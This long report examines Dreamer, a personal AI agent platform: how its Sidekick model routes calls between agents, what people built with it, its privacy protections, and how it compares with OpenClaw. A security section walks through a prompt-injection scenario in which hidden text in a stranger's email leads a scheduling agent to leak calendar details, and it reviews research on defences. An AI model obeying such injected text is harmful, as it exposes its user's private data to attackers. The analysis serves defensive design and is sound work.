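Sidekick needed information about what an agent could do before it could use it. When Sidekick built an app, it divided the code into functions that each did one job. Internal functions worked only inside the app. Exported functions could also be called by Sidekick from outside, and the editor marked them with a small icon. For example, the shopping list in a kitchen app might export the functions for adding an item and reading the list, but not the one that sets the width of a column.

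Sidekick did this without being asked. Most vibe-coded apps have no such entry points because their makers think about the screen, so another program could add an item only by imitating a person clicking and typing. On Dreamer, every finished agent could also serve as a tool for other agents. Swyx liked this because he could spend time getting one piece of software right and then reuse it in his next five apps.

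Agents had to call each other through Sidekick, which Singleton compared to a traffic cop. Sidekick checked each request against the user's permissions, then called the right function and returned the result.

The founders used groceries to explain how this worked. Suppose someone has a recipe agent and a separate shopping-list agent, and asks Sidekick to put the ingredients for a lasagne on the list. The calls would go roughly like this:

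1. Sidekick looks at the functions the user's agents export and finds one in the recipe agent that returns ingredients.
2. It calls that function with the name of the dish and gets back a list, such as 500 grams of minced beef, two tins of tomatoes and a packet of pasta sheets.
3. It looks at the shopping-list agent's function for adding items. If that function expects the name and the quantity separately, Sidekick splits each line into two.
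4. It calls the function. The shopping-list agent saves the items in its own database and sorts them, so that the shopper doesn't have to cross the supermarket twice for tomatoes and tomato paste.

Different people could have built the two agents without knowing about each other's work. Neither agent contained any code about the other, and the user could replace the recipe agent without changing the shopping list.

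Sidekick could also proceed if one of these agents was missing. Without a recipe agent, it could get the ingredients from Dreamer's built-in recipe tool or the web. If there was no shopping-list agent, it could list the ingredients in the conversation or build a list agent in a few minutes. The results would not be quite as good, because a recipe from the web wouldn't include the changes a family had made to its lasagne over the years, and a list in a chat wouldn't account for pasta already in the basket.

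A single app, like the recipe manager Ben described, could also do all this. For someone who only shops from recipes, one app is simpler and has fewer connections that can fail. Separate agents become worthwhile when several sources add to the same list, such as recipes, a note about cleaning products and a child's request for glue.

### Longer chains

Barra demonstrated a longer chain at the launch. A news agent sent an article to a read-it-later agent, which made an audio summary, and Sidekick posted the summary to Slack. Nobody had designed that sequence in advance. The Neuron wrote that agents "recruit other agents", but according to Singleton, each request between them passed through Sidekick.

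Singleton's better example of agents working together came from a user, since a founder's demonstration shows only that a chain can work once, with agents the founder has chosen. He had heard about it from a colleague on the morning of the interview. The user had built a to-do list that completed its own items and a recruiting agent that kept track of job candidates and could introduce them to people. The day before the interview, Dreamer added a tool for Granola, an app that takes notes in meetings, and the user connected it. A recruiting introduction he had promised in a meeting then appeared on his to-do list, which got the recruiting agent to make it.

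The user had built both agents before the Granola tool was available, so this is closer to what the founders had promised than a prepared demonstration would be. Still, it is only one success, which the chief executive reported second-hand within a day. The chief executive did not say whether the user saw the introduction before it went out, a detail that would matter to most people.

### What changes when a model makes the connections

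Barra's model for this was the Unix pipe. To find the most common words in a document, a Unix user can send the text to a program that puts each word on its own line, then to one that sorts the lines and one that counts repeats. Whoever wrote the sorting program didn't have to know about word counts. Because these programs read and write plain text, users can connect them in almost any order, but they have to know which programs exist, what each one produces and which order makes sense.

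On Dreamer, a person could ask for lasagne ingredients without knowing which functions the two agents exported, because Sidekick handled that. Sidekick could also handle small differences in format that would make a pipe fail. If one agent writes "2 tins chopped tomatoes" and another needs a product and a number, a pipe requires a programmer to write conversion code, while a language model can usually interpret both. This makes it practical to combine programs by amateurs who have never agreed on a format.

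The user gives up repeatability. A pipe does the same thing with the same input every time, so a programmer can reproduce a mistake and fix it for good. A model may put the tomatoes on the family's list on Monday and start a new list on Tuesday. It may merge "mince" with "minced beef" one week and buy both the next. These faults are hard to reproduce, and they look like success from the outside because every function carried out Sidekick's instructions.

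Small error rates also add up along a chain of agents. If each handoff succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, three handoffs in a row succeed about 86% of the time, and ten about 60%. These figures are only illustrative, because the founders published no success rate for chains of agents. In 2024 Singleton told Albergotti that the team had "a pretty good handle" on making agents dependable, and that the system would ask the user to approve the most sensitive actions. An agent would propose the action, and the operating system would present it "deterministically", meaning that fixed code rather than a model's judgement would put the question on the screen.

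Google Labs' *Agentception*, an experiment in which agents use other agents as tools, approaches the same problem differently by wrapping each tool in a small agent. This wrapper can correct a badly formed request and interpret an answer that arrives in an unexpected form. It can also answer a sub-agent's questions when no person is available. That lets the chain of agents continue, but it can remove the pause in which somebody would have caught a mistake. For example, if a recruiting agent asks which of two candidates called Anna to introduce, it is better to wait for a person to answer than to let the wrapper make a plausible guess.

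When something went wrong, users could look for the cause in the editor's activity record and test functions one at a time. Aerolab's designers also used Sidekick to understand how each app was behaving. For a chain that ran every day, a user could have Sidekick write an agent that always made the same requests in the same order. The agent's code would set the sequence, and the model would handle only the steps that needed judgement.

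## What did people use it for in email, scheduling, travel and study?

Most of the agents that people described in public did one job and did not rely on a long chain of other agents. The Decoder's *Meta acqui-hires Dreamer's entire team to bolster its lagging AI agent ambitions* lists email, scheduling, travel planning and study aids as typical uses, but gives no examples. Singleton told Latent Space that the top uses were in personal productivity. He also saw many agents that managed information, such as people's own documents and email, or public news that arrived too fast for anyone to read.

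Only a few agents have a name or a story attached to them, and most of the stories come from Singleton:

| Agent | Who built it | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar Hero | A member of Dreamer's community | Singleton, who used it every day |
| To-do list and recruiting agent | An outside user | Singleton, who heard about them from a colleague |
| Big Sky ski trip | Singleton | Singleton |
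| Weekend Activity Planner | Singleton didn't say | Singleton, who used it |
| Attain Finance's spending coach | Andrew, an alpha user | Singleton, who had seen Andrew demonstrate it |
| Restaurant Guru, Culture Finder, Virtual Try-On | Aerolab, with Dreamer's team | Aerolab |

### Email

One real agent read messages from a school and put the relevant events on the calendar, much like the invented school-email agent in the table of parts. The hard part is deciding what is relevant. A newsletter may give dates for six year groups when only two matter to the family, and a line such as "sports day moves to the following Thursday" makes sense only alongside an earlier email.

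Missing an event is a more serious mistake than adding an unwanted one, which a parent can delete in a second. If the agent misses the day when children need a packed lunch, the parent probably won't find out until a child has gone hungry. Nothing in the calendar shows that an event is missing, so a parent who has stopped reading the newsletters has no easy way to notice.

Users could also forward an email to Sidekick with instructions. For example, someone might forward a hotel confirmation and ask Sidekick to add the dates to their calendar. This saves less effort than an agent that watches the inbox, but it suits one-off jobs and lets the user decide which messages matter.

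Dreamer's farewell letter, as reported in PYMNTS's *Meta Recruits Dreamer Team to Scale Personalized AI Agents*, listed email first among the uses, before learning tools and health goals. That suggests email agents were common, but PYMNTS doesn't describe one, and nobody seems to have published how many messages such an agent handled correctly.

### Scheduling

Singleton began his demonstration with Calendar Hero, which he had installed from the gallery. When he had a meeting with someone he didn't know, the agent researched that person and gave him any history of contact between them, along with useful public information. It also produced his daily audio briefing.

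The history of past contact may be the most useful part, even when the other person seems to be a stranger. That person may have written to the user two years earlier, and a reminder would save some embarrassment. The public information is riskier because the agent can find a different person with the same name, and someone who hears the result while driving can't follow a link to check it.

Ben listed a similar agent that combined a user's work and personal calendars and made a daily podcast from them. Combining the calendars can reveal clashes, such as a client call during a school play. Aerolab also designed a briefing for Dreamer. Its sample screen for Monday 2 February 2026 has the headline "You have a very long day ahead" and a button to listen. Of the three, only Singleton described using a briefing regularly.

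The gallery also had several to-do lists that tried to complete their own items. Swyx said this was the AI app that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, most wanted. Ben described the idea more modestly, as a list that could research and start tasks before the user got to them.

The fullest example is the user whose recruiting agent made an introduction he had promised in a meeting. Singleton told the story in a few sentences, but from the way Dreamer worked, the steps were probably these:

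1. The user promises the introduction while Granola is taking notes.
2. The to-do agent reads the notes through the Granola tool, finds the promise and adds it to the list.
3. The new item starts a Sidekick task, which looks for a way to get it done.
4. The task finds that the user's recruiting agent has the candidate's details and can make introductions, so it asks Sidekick to call that agent.
5. The recruiting agent makes the introduction.

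The second step needs the most judgement, because people say "I should put you two in touch" both when they mean it and when they are being polite, and the notes may not show the difference. The fourth step was easy only because the user had already built an agent for this purpose. Without it, completing the task would have meant identifying the candidate, finding an address and writing a suitable message, and the process might have stopped at a draft. The case is therefore better evidence for the value of several connected agents than for what a to-do list could do alone.

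Singleton pointed out that many errands also end with a payment, and said some outside developers were already building tools that moved money. Without a tool that could pay, the list might find a good birthday present, but the user would have to buy it.

### Travel

Singleton's Big Sky app was for one group of friends on one weekend. It had the lift status, shared expenses, the weather forecast, details of where the group was staying, and restaurant notes from a friend who knew the resort well.

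The app only calculated the debts, and the friends settled up outside Dreamer. Singleton said a payment would have been possible if someone had built a tool for it. For a weekend among friends, the simpler version was probably better, because the group could have corrected a typo, such as $800 instead of $80, before anybody paid.

This was useful during a trip, but Singleton didn't describe it doing any of the planning, such as choosing the resort, comparing flights or booking the lodging. TBPN Digest's *Meta acquires Dreamer AI agent builder, entire team joining Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2026) lists trip planning among the things users built agents for, but doesn't name an agent that did it.

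Singleton used an agent called Weekend Activity Planner to suggest things to do near home. He and his wife, who have two children and a dog, used to spend a lot of time during the week deciding what to do at the weekend. On the morning of the interview, the agent had messaged him about Saturday's St Patrick's Day parade because Sidekick had saved the fact that he is Irish. He said planners like this were very popular on Dreamer.

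The suggestion was sensible, but an Irish family could easily have heard about a big public parade without an agent. A small event that suited both children and the dog would have been better evidence that the agent saved the couple work.

Aerolab made an app called Weekend Planner for the launch, and Singleton's agent may have been that app or a version of it. Users could choose moods such as "kid-friendly", "night out" and "go with the flow". Each suggestion had buttons to save it or ask for more or less like it. One sample screen shows a suggested 10 p.m. club concert labeled "good for kids". This was probably placeholder text, but a working planner could easily make the same mistake if it relied on the wrong tags.

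Two other Aerolab apps could have helped travelers in an unfamiliar city. Culture Finder recommended concerts and other events. Restaurant Guru gave tips for places where the user had a reservation, including what other customers ordered and praised. The sample entry for a café suggests a courgette dish with pistachio pesto and mentions the wine list. These examples come from the designers' portfolio, so they show what the apps were meant to do, not how good the advice was in daily use.

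### Study aids and other uses

There is only a general claim that people used Dreamer for study. TBPN Digest is the most specific, mentioning learning tools for children, language learning and help with citations. PYMNTS mentions learning tools, and The Decoder mentions study aids. All three covered the same announcement by Dreamer's team, so their agreement adds little evidence. None of them names a study agent or explains what material it used, what it produced or whether anyone learned from it.

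Singleton didn't describe an agent for studying either, in an interview of just over an hour. The closest example was translating Chinese podcasts into English, which helps people follow the podcasts but gives them little practice in Chinese. Ben mentioned an agent that saved web links with summaries and tags, to replace the discontinued reading app Pocket. A student could have used it for a reading list, but Ben didn't present it as a study aid.

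Dreamer had the parts for simple study agents. A vocabulary agent could have kept a list of words in its database, chosen ten each morning and read them aloud with the text-to-speech tool. An agent that helped with citations would have been harder to get right. Language models can invent references that look real, so it would have needed to check each one against a library catalogue or similar source.

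The lack of study examples may also reflect Dreamer's strengths. Its founders liked to show agents that combined a person's calendar, contacts and other apps, but flashcards need none of these, and an ordinary chatbot can already test someone on French verbs.

Other agents included one that Singleton used to pick out AI news that would interest him. Virtual Try-On, another of Aerolab's apps, put clothes on a photo of the user and saved the results in a collection. TBPN Digest also lists personal finance and receipt scanning as uses. Singleton said that people were making small apps for their partners and work teams, and that Dreamer's own staff ran much of the company with agents.

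### How the results reached people

An agent's results could appear in several places, and the best one depended on the job. Dashboard widgets suited things people check briefly, such as the weather. The feed was better for work an agent had finished in the background. Singleton's briefing went to his podcast app because he wanted it in the car, while the parade suggestion came as a message because he hadn't asked for it and might not have looked.

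Every app also worked on a phone, so Singleton could build his conference planner mostly at a desk and then carry the schedule with him. Users could talk to Sidekick aloud in Dreamer's phone app. They could also get results by email or through a browser extension, without visiting Dreamer's site. Singleton said the team had found it "incredibly powerful" to put results in apps that people already used.

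A visitor to Product Hunt, a site where people discover and vote on new products, compared Dreamer to "iGoogle... but made by agents". iGoogle, which Google closed in 2013, was a personal home page where people arranged small boxes for news, weather and email. The comparison fits Dreamer's dashboard well, but it fits the podcasts and messages less well because those reached people who had no page open.

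### Remixing

A user who installed an agent from the gallery could change it by telling Sidekick what should be different. Dreamer called this remixing. Sharing, by contrast, let friends or colleagues use the builder's own copy. Singleton's friends shared one Big Sky app because they needed to see the same expenses. Another group going to the same resort would have wanted a remix with its own lodging and restaurants.

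Aerolab thought that remixing, more than the agents themselves, made designing for Dreamer different. Its designers expected people to adapt a restaurant app to their neighbourhood, diet and schedule, or a news briefing to their calendar. These small changes matter a lot to one person, but a company with millions of customers has little reason to make each of them.

Taste was another reason. Singleton published his conference planner in the gallery and said Swyx might want something different. Swyx thought he could publish a basic version with good defaults for everyone at the conference to customise.

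Remixing should also have helped beginners, who often don't know what to ask for. It is easier to tell a working weekend planner to "leave out anything that costs more than $50" than to describe a whole planner from scratch. But the new owner also got any faults in the original and could introduce others. For example, a remixed app could lose an old rule during an edit, as the schedulers did in Vir and colleagues' tests.

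If the first builder of a popular planner fixes a fault in it, people who remixed it earlier may still have the faulty version. Merging the fix with their own changes would be hard for people who can't read code. A Product Hunt commenter asked how Dreamer handled copies, versions and several people editing together, but none of the other comments there answers the question.

### Accounts from outside users

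First-hand accounts of particular agents are very hard to find, even on Product Hunt, where members try new software and comment on it. According to the launch tracker hunted.space, Dreamer appeared there on 20 February 2026, three days after the beta opened. It received 140 upvotes and came seventh that day, but got only four comments. Apart from the iGoogle comparison, these are mostly good wishes and questions, and none describes an agent the commenter had built.

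Someone in a small business-development team wanted an agent to follow up sales leads, but had found that most such tools assumed knowledge of programming interfaces. They asked how hard it would be for a non-technical person to build a first agent. Dreamer wanted users like this, and a reply from somebody who had tried it would have been valuable evidence.

Ben's article lists examples of what people could build, but includes no account of using any of them for a week. He published it on the day the beta opened, when few outsiders had had the chance to use them that long.

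The lack of public accounts is understandable, since the beta had been open for only about five weeks when the team joined Meta and many applicants were still on the waitlist. The most useful agents may also have been the least suitable to post publicly, because a screenshot of an email agent at work shows the user's email.

The remaining evidence is secondhand: Singleton said many people had told him that Dreamer had changed their lives. A chief executive is more likely to hear and repeat praise like this than accounts from people who gave up on the product.

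Singleton also described Andrew, an alpha user from outside the company who built Attain Finance, a tool that gave agents access to a user's financial data. Andrew also made an agent that analysed a person's purchases and suggested ways to save, which Singleton compared to a fitness coach for money. When Andrew showed it to Dreamer's team, it first recommended that he buy fewer burritos, and he agreed that this would save him the most.

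## Could Dreamer be trusted with email, calendars and personal memory?

Many useful Dreamer agents needed access to a user's inbox, calendar or bank account. Andrew's agent, for example, had to read what he bought before it could advise him to buy fewer burritos. Singleton told Latent Space that software acting for someone is "only useful if you can trust it". In November 2024, before there was a product, he told SiliconANGLE that agents would need "a reimagined privacy model".

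The model his team built was probably good at containing an agent that made mistakes or took more than it needed. It offered less protection against malicious instructions hidden in a message, which are the main danger for any agent that reads email. Both judgements rest on the founders' descriptions, because nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of Dreamer's security.

### Five protections

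The founders described five main protections, which dealt with different threats:

| Protection | Threat it answered | What it could not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for each tool when the user installed an agent | An agent that collects data it has no use for | Misuse of a tool the user had allowed |
| Isolated virtual machines | Code that reads another user's files or another program's data | Leaks through tools the agent was allowed to use |
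| Review of contributed tools | A tool that steals or mishandles data | Hostile text that an honest tool delivers |
| Private by default | Accidental exposure to other users | A builder who makes the wrong data public |
| Full access for Sidekick alone | Agents that pool a user's data without the user knowing | A wrong decision by Sidekick |

Users would have noticed the permissions most. Someone installing a recipe agent from the gallery could see Gmail among its tools, wonder why, and refuse. But people rarely read such requests carefully when they are eager to try something. Android, which several of the founders had worked on, listed an app's permissions at installation until 2015, and many people accepted the list without reading it. Google then had apps ask for access to the camera or contacts when they first needed it, because a request makes more sense at that moment.

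The permissions may also have been too broad. Gmail can search, send and delete messages, while an agent that summarises newsletters only needs to read them. Singleton didn't tell Latent Space whether a user could allow one of these actions and forbid the others.

Dreamer used virtual machines to isolate the programs it ran. Sidekick wrote programs that their owners never read, and engineers could upload any code, so the company had to assume that some programs would misbehave. Isolation keeps such a program away from other programs' files, but it doesn't prevent misuse of the access a user has granted. For example, an agent allowed to read the inbox and send email can send out what it reads.

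Singleton said little about how Dreamer reviewed outside developers' tools. He mentioned "quite a detailed security review" with the company behind Attain Finance, but didn't say what the reviewers looked for. Each tool was a server, so its developer could change it after it passed review. Singleton didn't say whether Dreamer checked tools again, or whether anyone reviewed the agents that users published in the gallery.

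The fifth protection stopped agents from directly accessing each other's data. A horoscope agent, for example, had to go through Sidekick to get last month's purchases from a finance agent. The one exception to Sidekick's special position was the command-line kit for engineers, which, according to Singleton, had full access to the rest of the platform, acting as the user. A builder who downloaded an agent and edited it with Claude Code might therefore have given a program on a laptop the same access as the account's owner. This is a normal arrangement for engineers, and someone like Singleton's sister would never have encountered it.

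None of these measures protected users from Dreamer itself or its suppliers. The company hosted the databases, and when a language model summarised an email, the text had to reach the servers that ran the model. Dreamer also handled other people's information. Calendar Hero looked up people who had agreed only to a meeting, and people who wrote to a Dreamer user had not chosen to have an agent read their messages.

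### What Sidekick remembered

New users began with a conversation in which Sidekick asked what they cared about. Sidekick saved facts about them and added more over time. This memory lasted between sessions and different agents could use it, which is how the weekend planner came to suggest a St Patrick's Day parade to Singleton.

According to the founders, an agent requested the single fact it needed from Sidekick instead of receiving the user's whole memory. A weather agent, for example, could get the user's city without getting the children's names. This limits what a badly built agent can leak, but it works less well if the agent can keep making requests, because many harmless answers can add up to a detailed profile.

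Users could view and delete the stored facts, but deletion may not have reached every copy. An agent with its own database could presumably save an answer there, and deleting the fact from Sidekick's memory would not necessarily delete that copy. Singleton didn't explain to Latent Space how Dreamer handled this.

Inspecting the memory also lets users correct false facts. If Sidekick saved something untrue from an email or a web page, every agent that retrieved it would get the wrong information until the user corrected it, and most people would look only after something had gone wrong.

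The team's first memory system stored large numbers of facts in a vector database. A model turns each fact into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with a question, and the database returns the facts whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Closeness is often measured by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*, treated as arrows. The cosine is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

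Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose "What should we cook on Saturday?" becomes (0.8, 0.3), "The children are vegetarian" becomes (0.9, 0.1) and "The passports expire in June" becomes (0.1, 0.9). The question scores 0.97 against the first fact and 0.45 against the second, so the system fetches the fact about the children and gives it to the language model along with the question.

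Singleton said this worked but was far more complicated than Dreamer needed. Somebody has to decide how to divide up the facts, how many to fetch, and what to do when a better embedding model comes out. Matching by similarity can also return outdated facts, because it only measures whether two texts are about the same thing. "We live in Dublin" and "We have moved to San Francisco" are both good matches for a question about the family's home.

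Facts about one person may not need such a search. Five hundred facts of 15 words each come to 7,500 words, and the leading models of early 2026 could read many times that at once. The team also tried knowledge graphs, which store people and things along with the links between them, and implemented most of the published ideas about agent memory that Singleton thought his interviewer would have seen. It settled on a system he described only as similar to the memory in many other products. In March 2026, more than one employee of the 17-person company was still working on memory.

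Singleton gave complexity as the reason for the change and didn't mention privacy. But a similarity search can be awkward for privacy because it returns whatever resembles the query. A question about weekend plans might bring back a hospital appointment. A request for one named fact, such as the user's home city, is easier to control.

### One database, several owners

The founders said that Dreamer kept users' data physically separated. That seems to conflict with the design of shared agents, which kept all their users' records in one database with an owner marked on each row.

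On the ski trip, for example, one row might have held Singleton's payment for lift passes and the next a friend's payment for groceries. Engineers call this logical separation, which means the rows are stored together and software controls who can see each one. With physical separation, the rows would be in different files or on different machines.

The difference matters if the software that checks ownership fails, because a shared database can then return everybody's rows, while a separate one has no one else's rows to return. The founders' two descriptions could both be accurate if they apply to different cases. An agent that only one person used had its own database, so that person's records were stored apart from everyone else's. When several people shared an agent, their records were in the same database.

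Checking ownership in Dreamer's own software was still a sensible choice, because a vibe-coded app couldn't leave the check out by accident. But a mistake by the engineers who wrote the check could affect every shared agent on the service.

Dreamer normally identified people by their sign-in, but Singleton's friends opened the ski app from a text message before they had joined. He didn't explain how the service identified them. If the link alone was enough, anyone who received a forwarded copy could have seen where the group was staying and when.

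### How the kernel comparison breaks down

The row check resembles a Unix kernel's file permission check. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel looks up which user the program is running for, who owns the file and what access the owner has allowed. It compares these values to permit or refuse the request. The same values always give the same result, and the file's contents don't affect it.

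The founders compared Sidekick to a kernel, but Singleton described two different kinds of check. Sidekick took account of which tools the user had let an agent use, which ordinary code can look up. It also made sure that a request was "aligned with my own interests", as Singleton put it. A language model has to judge that, because there is no stored answer.

A model's judgement can be useful in deciding which requests between agents to allow. Suppose a recipe agent may ask a calendar agent about guests. It needs to know how many people are coming on Saturday to work out how much food to buy, but it doesn't need every appointment from the past year, even if the same function supplies both answers. A fixed rule will catch the second request only if somebody anticipated it, while a model might notice that the request has nothing to do with dinner.

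The risk to private data depends on whether the model can only refuse requests or can also grant them. If code checks the permissions first and the model can then only refuse suspicious requests, its mistakes can't expose more data than the permissions already allow. But if the model can also approve requests the permissions don't cover, one bad judgement can expose private data. Singleton did not tell Latent Space which arrangement Dreamer used.

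bfilar (2026), in *Secure-by-Design Agents*, argues for keeping this decision out of the model's hands. The post describes two agents that the email-security company Sublime Security runs for its customers. A separate layer of software checks each action against a list of permissions, however the agent arrived at it. "The agents can reason differently, but they can't act differently than their permissions allow." It is a company engineer's account of the company's own product, but the principle is an old one in computer security.

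Jean-Denis Greze, who runs the assistant company Town, warned in an interview with Platformer that pooling everyone's files carelessly could put people's salaries in a spreadsheet by mistake. But he predicted that within five years people will trust specially trained models to enforce a company's privacy policies on their own. If he is right, Dreamer's founders were early, and their users would have been relying on models not yet ready for that job.

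Fixed permissions can stop a program from opening a forbidden file, but if the program is allowed to send email, they can't block only the emails the user wouldn't want sent. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. An agent that reads messages from strangers is especially easy to trick this way.

### An email from a stranger

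A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it cannot always tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides text in an email, web page or file, and an agent that reads it treats the hidden text as an instruction. Willison (2025), a software developer who has tested many AI tools, called language models "inherently gullible" for this reason.

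Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published a few months before Dreamer opened, uses an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot to explain the danger. Email-Bot reads new messages, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. Meta's rule, as Samsen Knowledge's *Agents Rule of Two* summarises it, is that an agent may have no more than two of these properties unless a person approves what it does:

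- It processes input from sources that nobody has reason to trust.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

The rule extends an earlier warning by Willison about stolen data. Meta's version also covers damage an agent could do, such as deleting appointments or buying something.

An agent that arranges meetings could easily have had all three properties on Dreamer. Suppose an email from a stranger starts the agent, which checks the user's calendar and replies with some free times. One day the email also contains hidden text meant to make the agent reveal more. Dreamer's protections would come into play at different stages:

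1. **The email arrives.** Ordinary code could ignore every sender who isn't in the address book, and no hidden text would change that. But the agent's purpose is to answer new people, so the user would probably leave this filter off. Hidden text might also fool a filter that relied on a language model.
2. **The agent's model reads the email.** None of the five protections helps at this point. The virtual machine is working normally, and the Gmail tool has correctly delivered a real message.
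3. **The agent reads the calendar.** Tool permissions now limit the harm. If the user never gave the agent access to bank records, it can't fetch them. It may still be able to read the whole calendar, including a medical appointment or the week when the house will be empty.
4. **The agent asks Sidekick for something else.** This could be a fact from memory or a function in another agent. A fixed rule could refuse anything the user hadn't allowed. If Sidekick judges the request instead, the result depends on how convincing it looks. A meeting agent that asks for the user's home address could have a perfectly good reason.
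5. **The agent sends its reply.** The user has allowed it to send email, so the permission check passes. By now only a person's approval, or a fixed rule about what the message may contain, can reliably stop the leak.

An agent's permissions would therefore limit the damage it could do, and the actual damage within that limit would depend on the model's judgement. A user who gave an agent fewer tools would have been safer, whatever Sidekick did.

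A better design for this agent would remove one of Meta's three properties. The agent could answer only people the user already knows, though that defeats its purpose. It could write drafts and leave the sending to the user. Or ordinary code could read the calendar and put the free times into a standard reply, so that the model never saw the appointments. In that version, someone who tricked the agent would learn little more than when the user was free. Dreamer had all the parts for such an agent, but a beginner would have had to know to ask for it, or Sidekick would have had to suggest it.

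Singleton had promised in 2024 that users would approve the most sensitive actions. This works well for a bank transfer, but a meeting agent that sends 20 replies a day would ask for approval 600 times a month, and people tend to stop reading such frequent requests carefully. Asking only about unusual messages would be less tiresome, but would require a way to identify them.

### How much can a model's judgement stop?

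Research from this period gave little reason to trust a model to resist hidden instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. An ordinary spammer would have done worse than these determined experts, but could try again with every email sent to the agent.

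Telling the model to be careful doesn't seem to solve the problem either. The speaker in *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, tried to reduce agents' privacy failures by changing their standing instructions and found that this "did not help very much". That raises a concern about Dreamer, whose users controlled their agents mainly by writing English. An instruction such as "never share my address" tells an agent what the user wants but doesn't block it from sharing the address.

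The industry usually combines several defences. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an association of leading AI companies, sorts them into layers: the model, the guardrails and architecture around it, the harness that runs it, and its tools. Dreamer had defences in most of these layers, which counts in its favour. But the brief, published in June 2026 after Dreamer's team had left for Meta, ends with a list of technical problems that were still unsolved.

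Singleton later described a stricter arrangement for Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026. Wheatley (2026), in *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse*, compares it with OpenClaw and similar products. Singleton, by then a vice president of engineering at Meta's AI lab, said that a component called Sentinel checks everything leaving the agent's virtual machine. Sentinel either finds a policy that permits the action or asks the user. The question doesn't pass through the agent's model, so hidden text in an email can't change its wording.

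Muse also limits some kinds of harm without relying on judgement. Wheatley reports that it buys things with a single-use card number, so it never has the user's real card details to give away. Even so, Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that prompt injection occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in tests before the launch.

Dreamer's founders may have built similar checks without describing them in public, and there is no evidence that Muse uses Dreamer's code. But in March Singleton emphasized an agent that understood the user's expectations and interests, and by September he was emphasizing a checkpoint outside the agent.

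### Beginners with powerful agents

Ben's launch article praised Sidekick as a "privacy layer" that controlled which data each app could use. Some of his readers were less comfortable. One, a former technologist, wrote that the idea of non-technical people creating agents with access to most of their personal and financial systems was "downright scary". The reader admitted that the danger hadn't occurred to them until they read an essay about OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. A parent who wanted help with school emails would probably be even less likely to notice it.

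Willison had expressed the same worry a year earlier, when he asked how anyone could release such agents to "regular human beings without enormous problems coming up". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, objects to how much access agents need. Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* reports her argument that an agent with access to calendars, cards, contacts and messages breaks the "blood-brain barrier" between apps and the operating system. An agent that the owner has allowed to read the screen can read Signal messages, even though Signal protects them on their way to the phone.

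The founders don't seem to have answered Ben's readers directly. Singleton replied in general terms in the Latent Space interview, arguing for shared foundations because vibe-coded apps would otherwise take data freely. He also pointed to his years of keeping very important information secure, and said the arrangement with Sidekick at the centre was "working very well".

A beginner determined to have an email agent would probably have been safer on Dreamer than with a home-made program that held the passwords to all their accounts. Dreamer separated programs from each other, prompted users about tools and checked who owned each record. Few beginners would have done any of this themselves.

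It is a weaker answer to the reader who wondered whether beginners should have such agents at all. The technical work that Dreamer removed had also kept most people from connecting their inbox to an AI model. Engineers who set up an agent by hand at least have to choose what it can access. On Dreamer, a user could make that choice in a few taps without ever having heard of prompt injection.

There is little public evidence on whether Dreamer could be trusted with personal data. No independent audit or security test of it has come to light, nor has the privacy policy that applied during the beta. Without the policy, it is unclear how long the company kept deleted facts, which employees could open a user's database, or what its model suppliers could do with the text they received.

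There is no known report of a breach, a leak or a successful prompt injection on Dreamer. That is only mildly reassuring, since the beta was open for about five weeks, behind a waitlist, and a small new service is not an obvious target. Users also might not have noticed if an agent had shared their private information with a stranger. The only security review Singleton described in any detail was for Attain Finance, in which Dreamer was checking another company's software.

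## How did Dreamer compare with rival agent builders?

In February 2026, people who wanted a personal agent had alternatives to waiting for a place on Dreamer. They could run an agent like OpenClaw on a computer at home, as Ben did, or have a coding tool like Claude Code write the software they wanted. Other online services, such as Tasklet, carried out plain-English instructions on a schedule, and the large AI companies were adding similar features, such as Claude Cowork, to their chatbots.

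On launch day, Ben wrote that Dreamer was the closest thing he had seen to making personal agents accessible to everyone. That was one user's impression, and he didn't describe giving the same job to each product. People who wrote about the rivals had their own projects and standards, so their accounts show what users had to do with each product and what they got from it, but aren't enough to rank the products.

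### OpenClaw's appeal

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 and changed its name several times, so articles from January 2026 call it Clawdbot or Moltbot. Users message it through an app such as Telegram or Slack. OpenClaw passes each request to a language model, which users usually pay for separately, and then runs commands, writes scripts or uses connected services based on the model's response.

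In MacStories' *OpenClaw Showed Me What the Future of Personal AI Assistants Looks Like* (2026), Federico Viticci describes using OpenClaw on a Mac mini for about a week. He connected it to his email, notes, to-do list, lights and speakers. When it lacked an ability, he asked it to add one. For example, he sent it an article about a way to transcribe recordings, and two minutes later it had written a skill for transcribing his voice messages.

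He also used OpenClaw to replace one of his automations on Zapier, a paid service that connects apps. After each issue of his weekly newsletter, he needs a new project in his to-do app for the next one. OpenClaw set up a script that checks the newsletter's feed every few hours and, when a new issue appears, creates a project with the next issue number. Setting this up took five minutes of conversation.

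Much of this resembles what Dreamer offered. Viticci received a daily report with an audio version, like the briefing Singleton played in his car. But Dreamer built a separate app for each job, while OpenClaw was a single agent that kept gaining abilities. OpenClaw stored its memory and settings in text files on the Mac, so Viticci could read, search and edit them with any program. Dreamer's users could view and delete what Sidekick remembered, but the company held the data.

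OpenClaw became popular quickly. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reported more than 116,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and by 2 March it had 247,000. Stars are closer to bookmarks than to a count of users, and they come mostly from programmers. Gruber (2026), of the technology blog Daring Fireball, noticed that all the excitement came from people who already understood the software. Viticci himself called OpenClaw "a tinkerer's laboratory".

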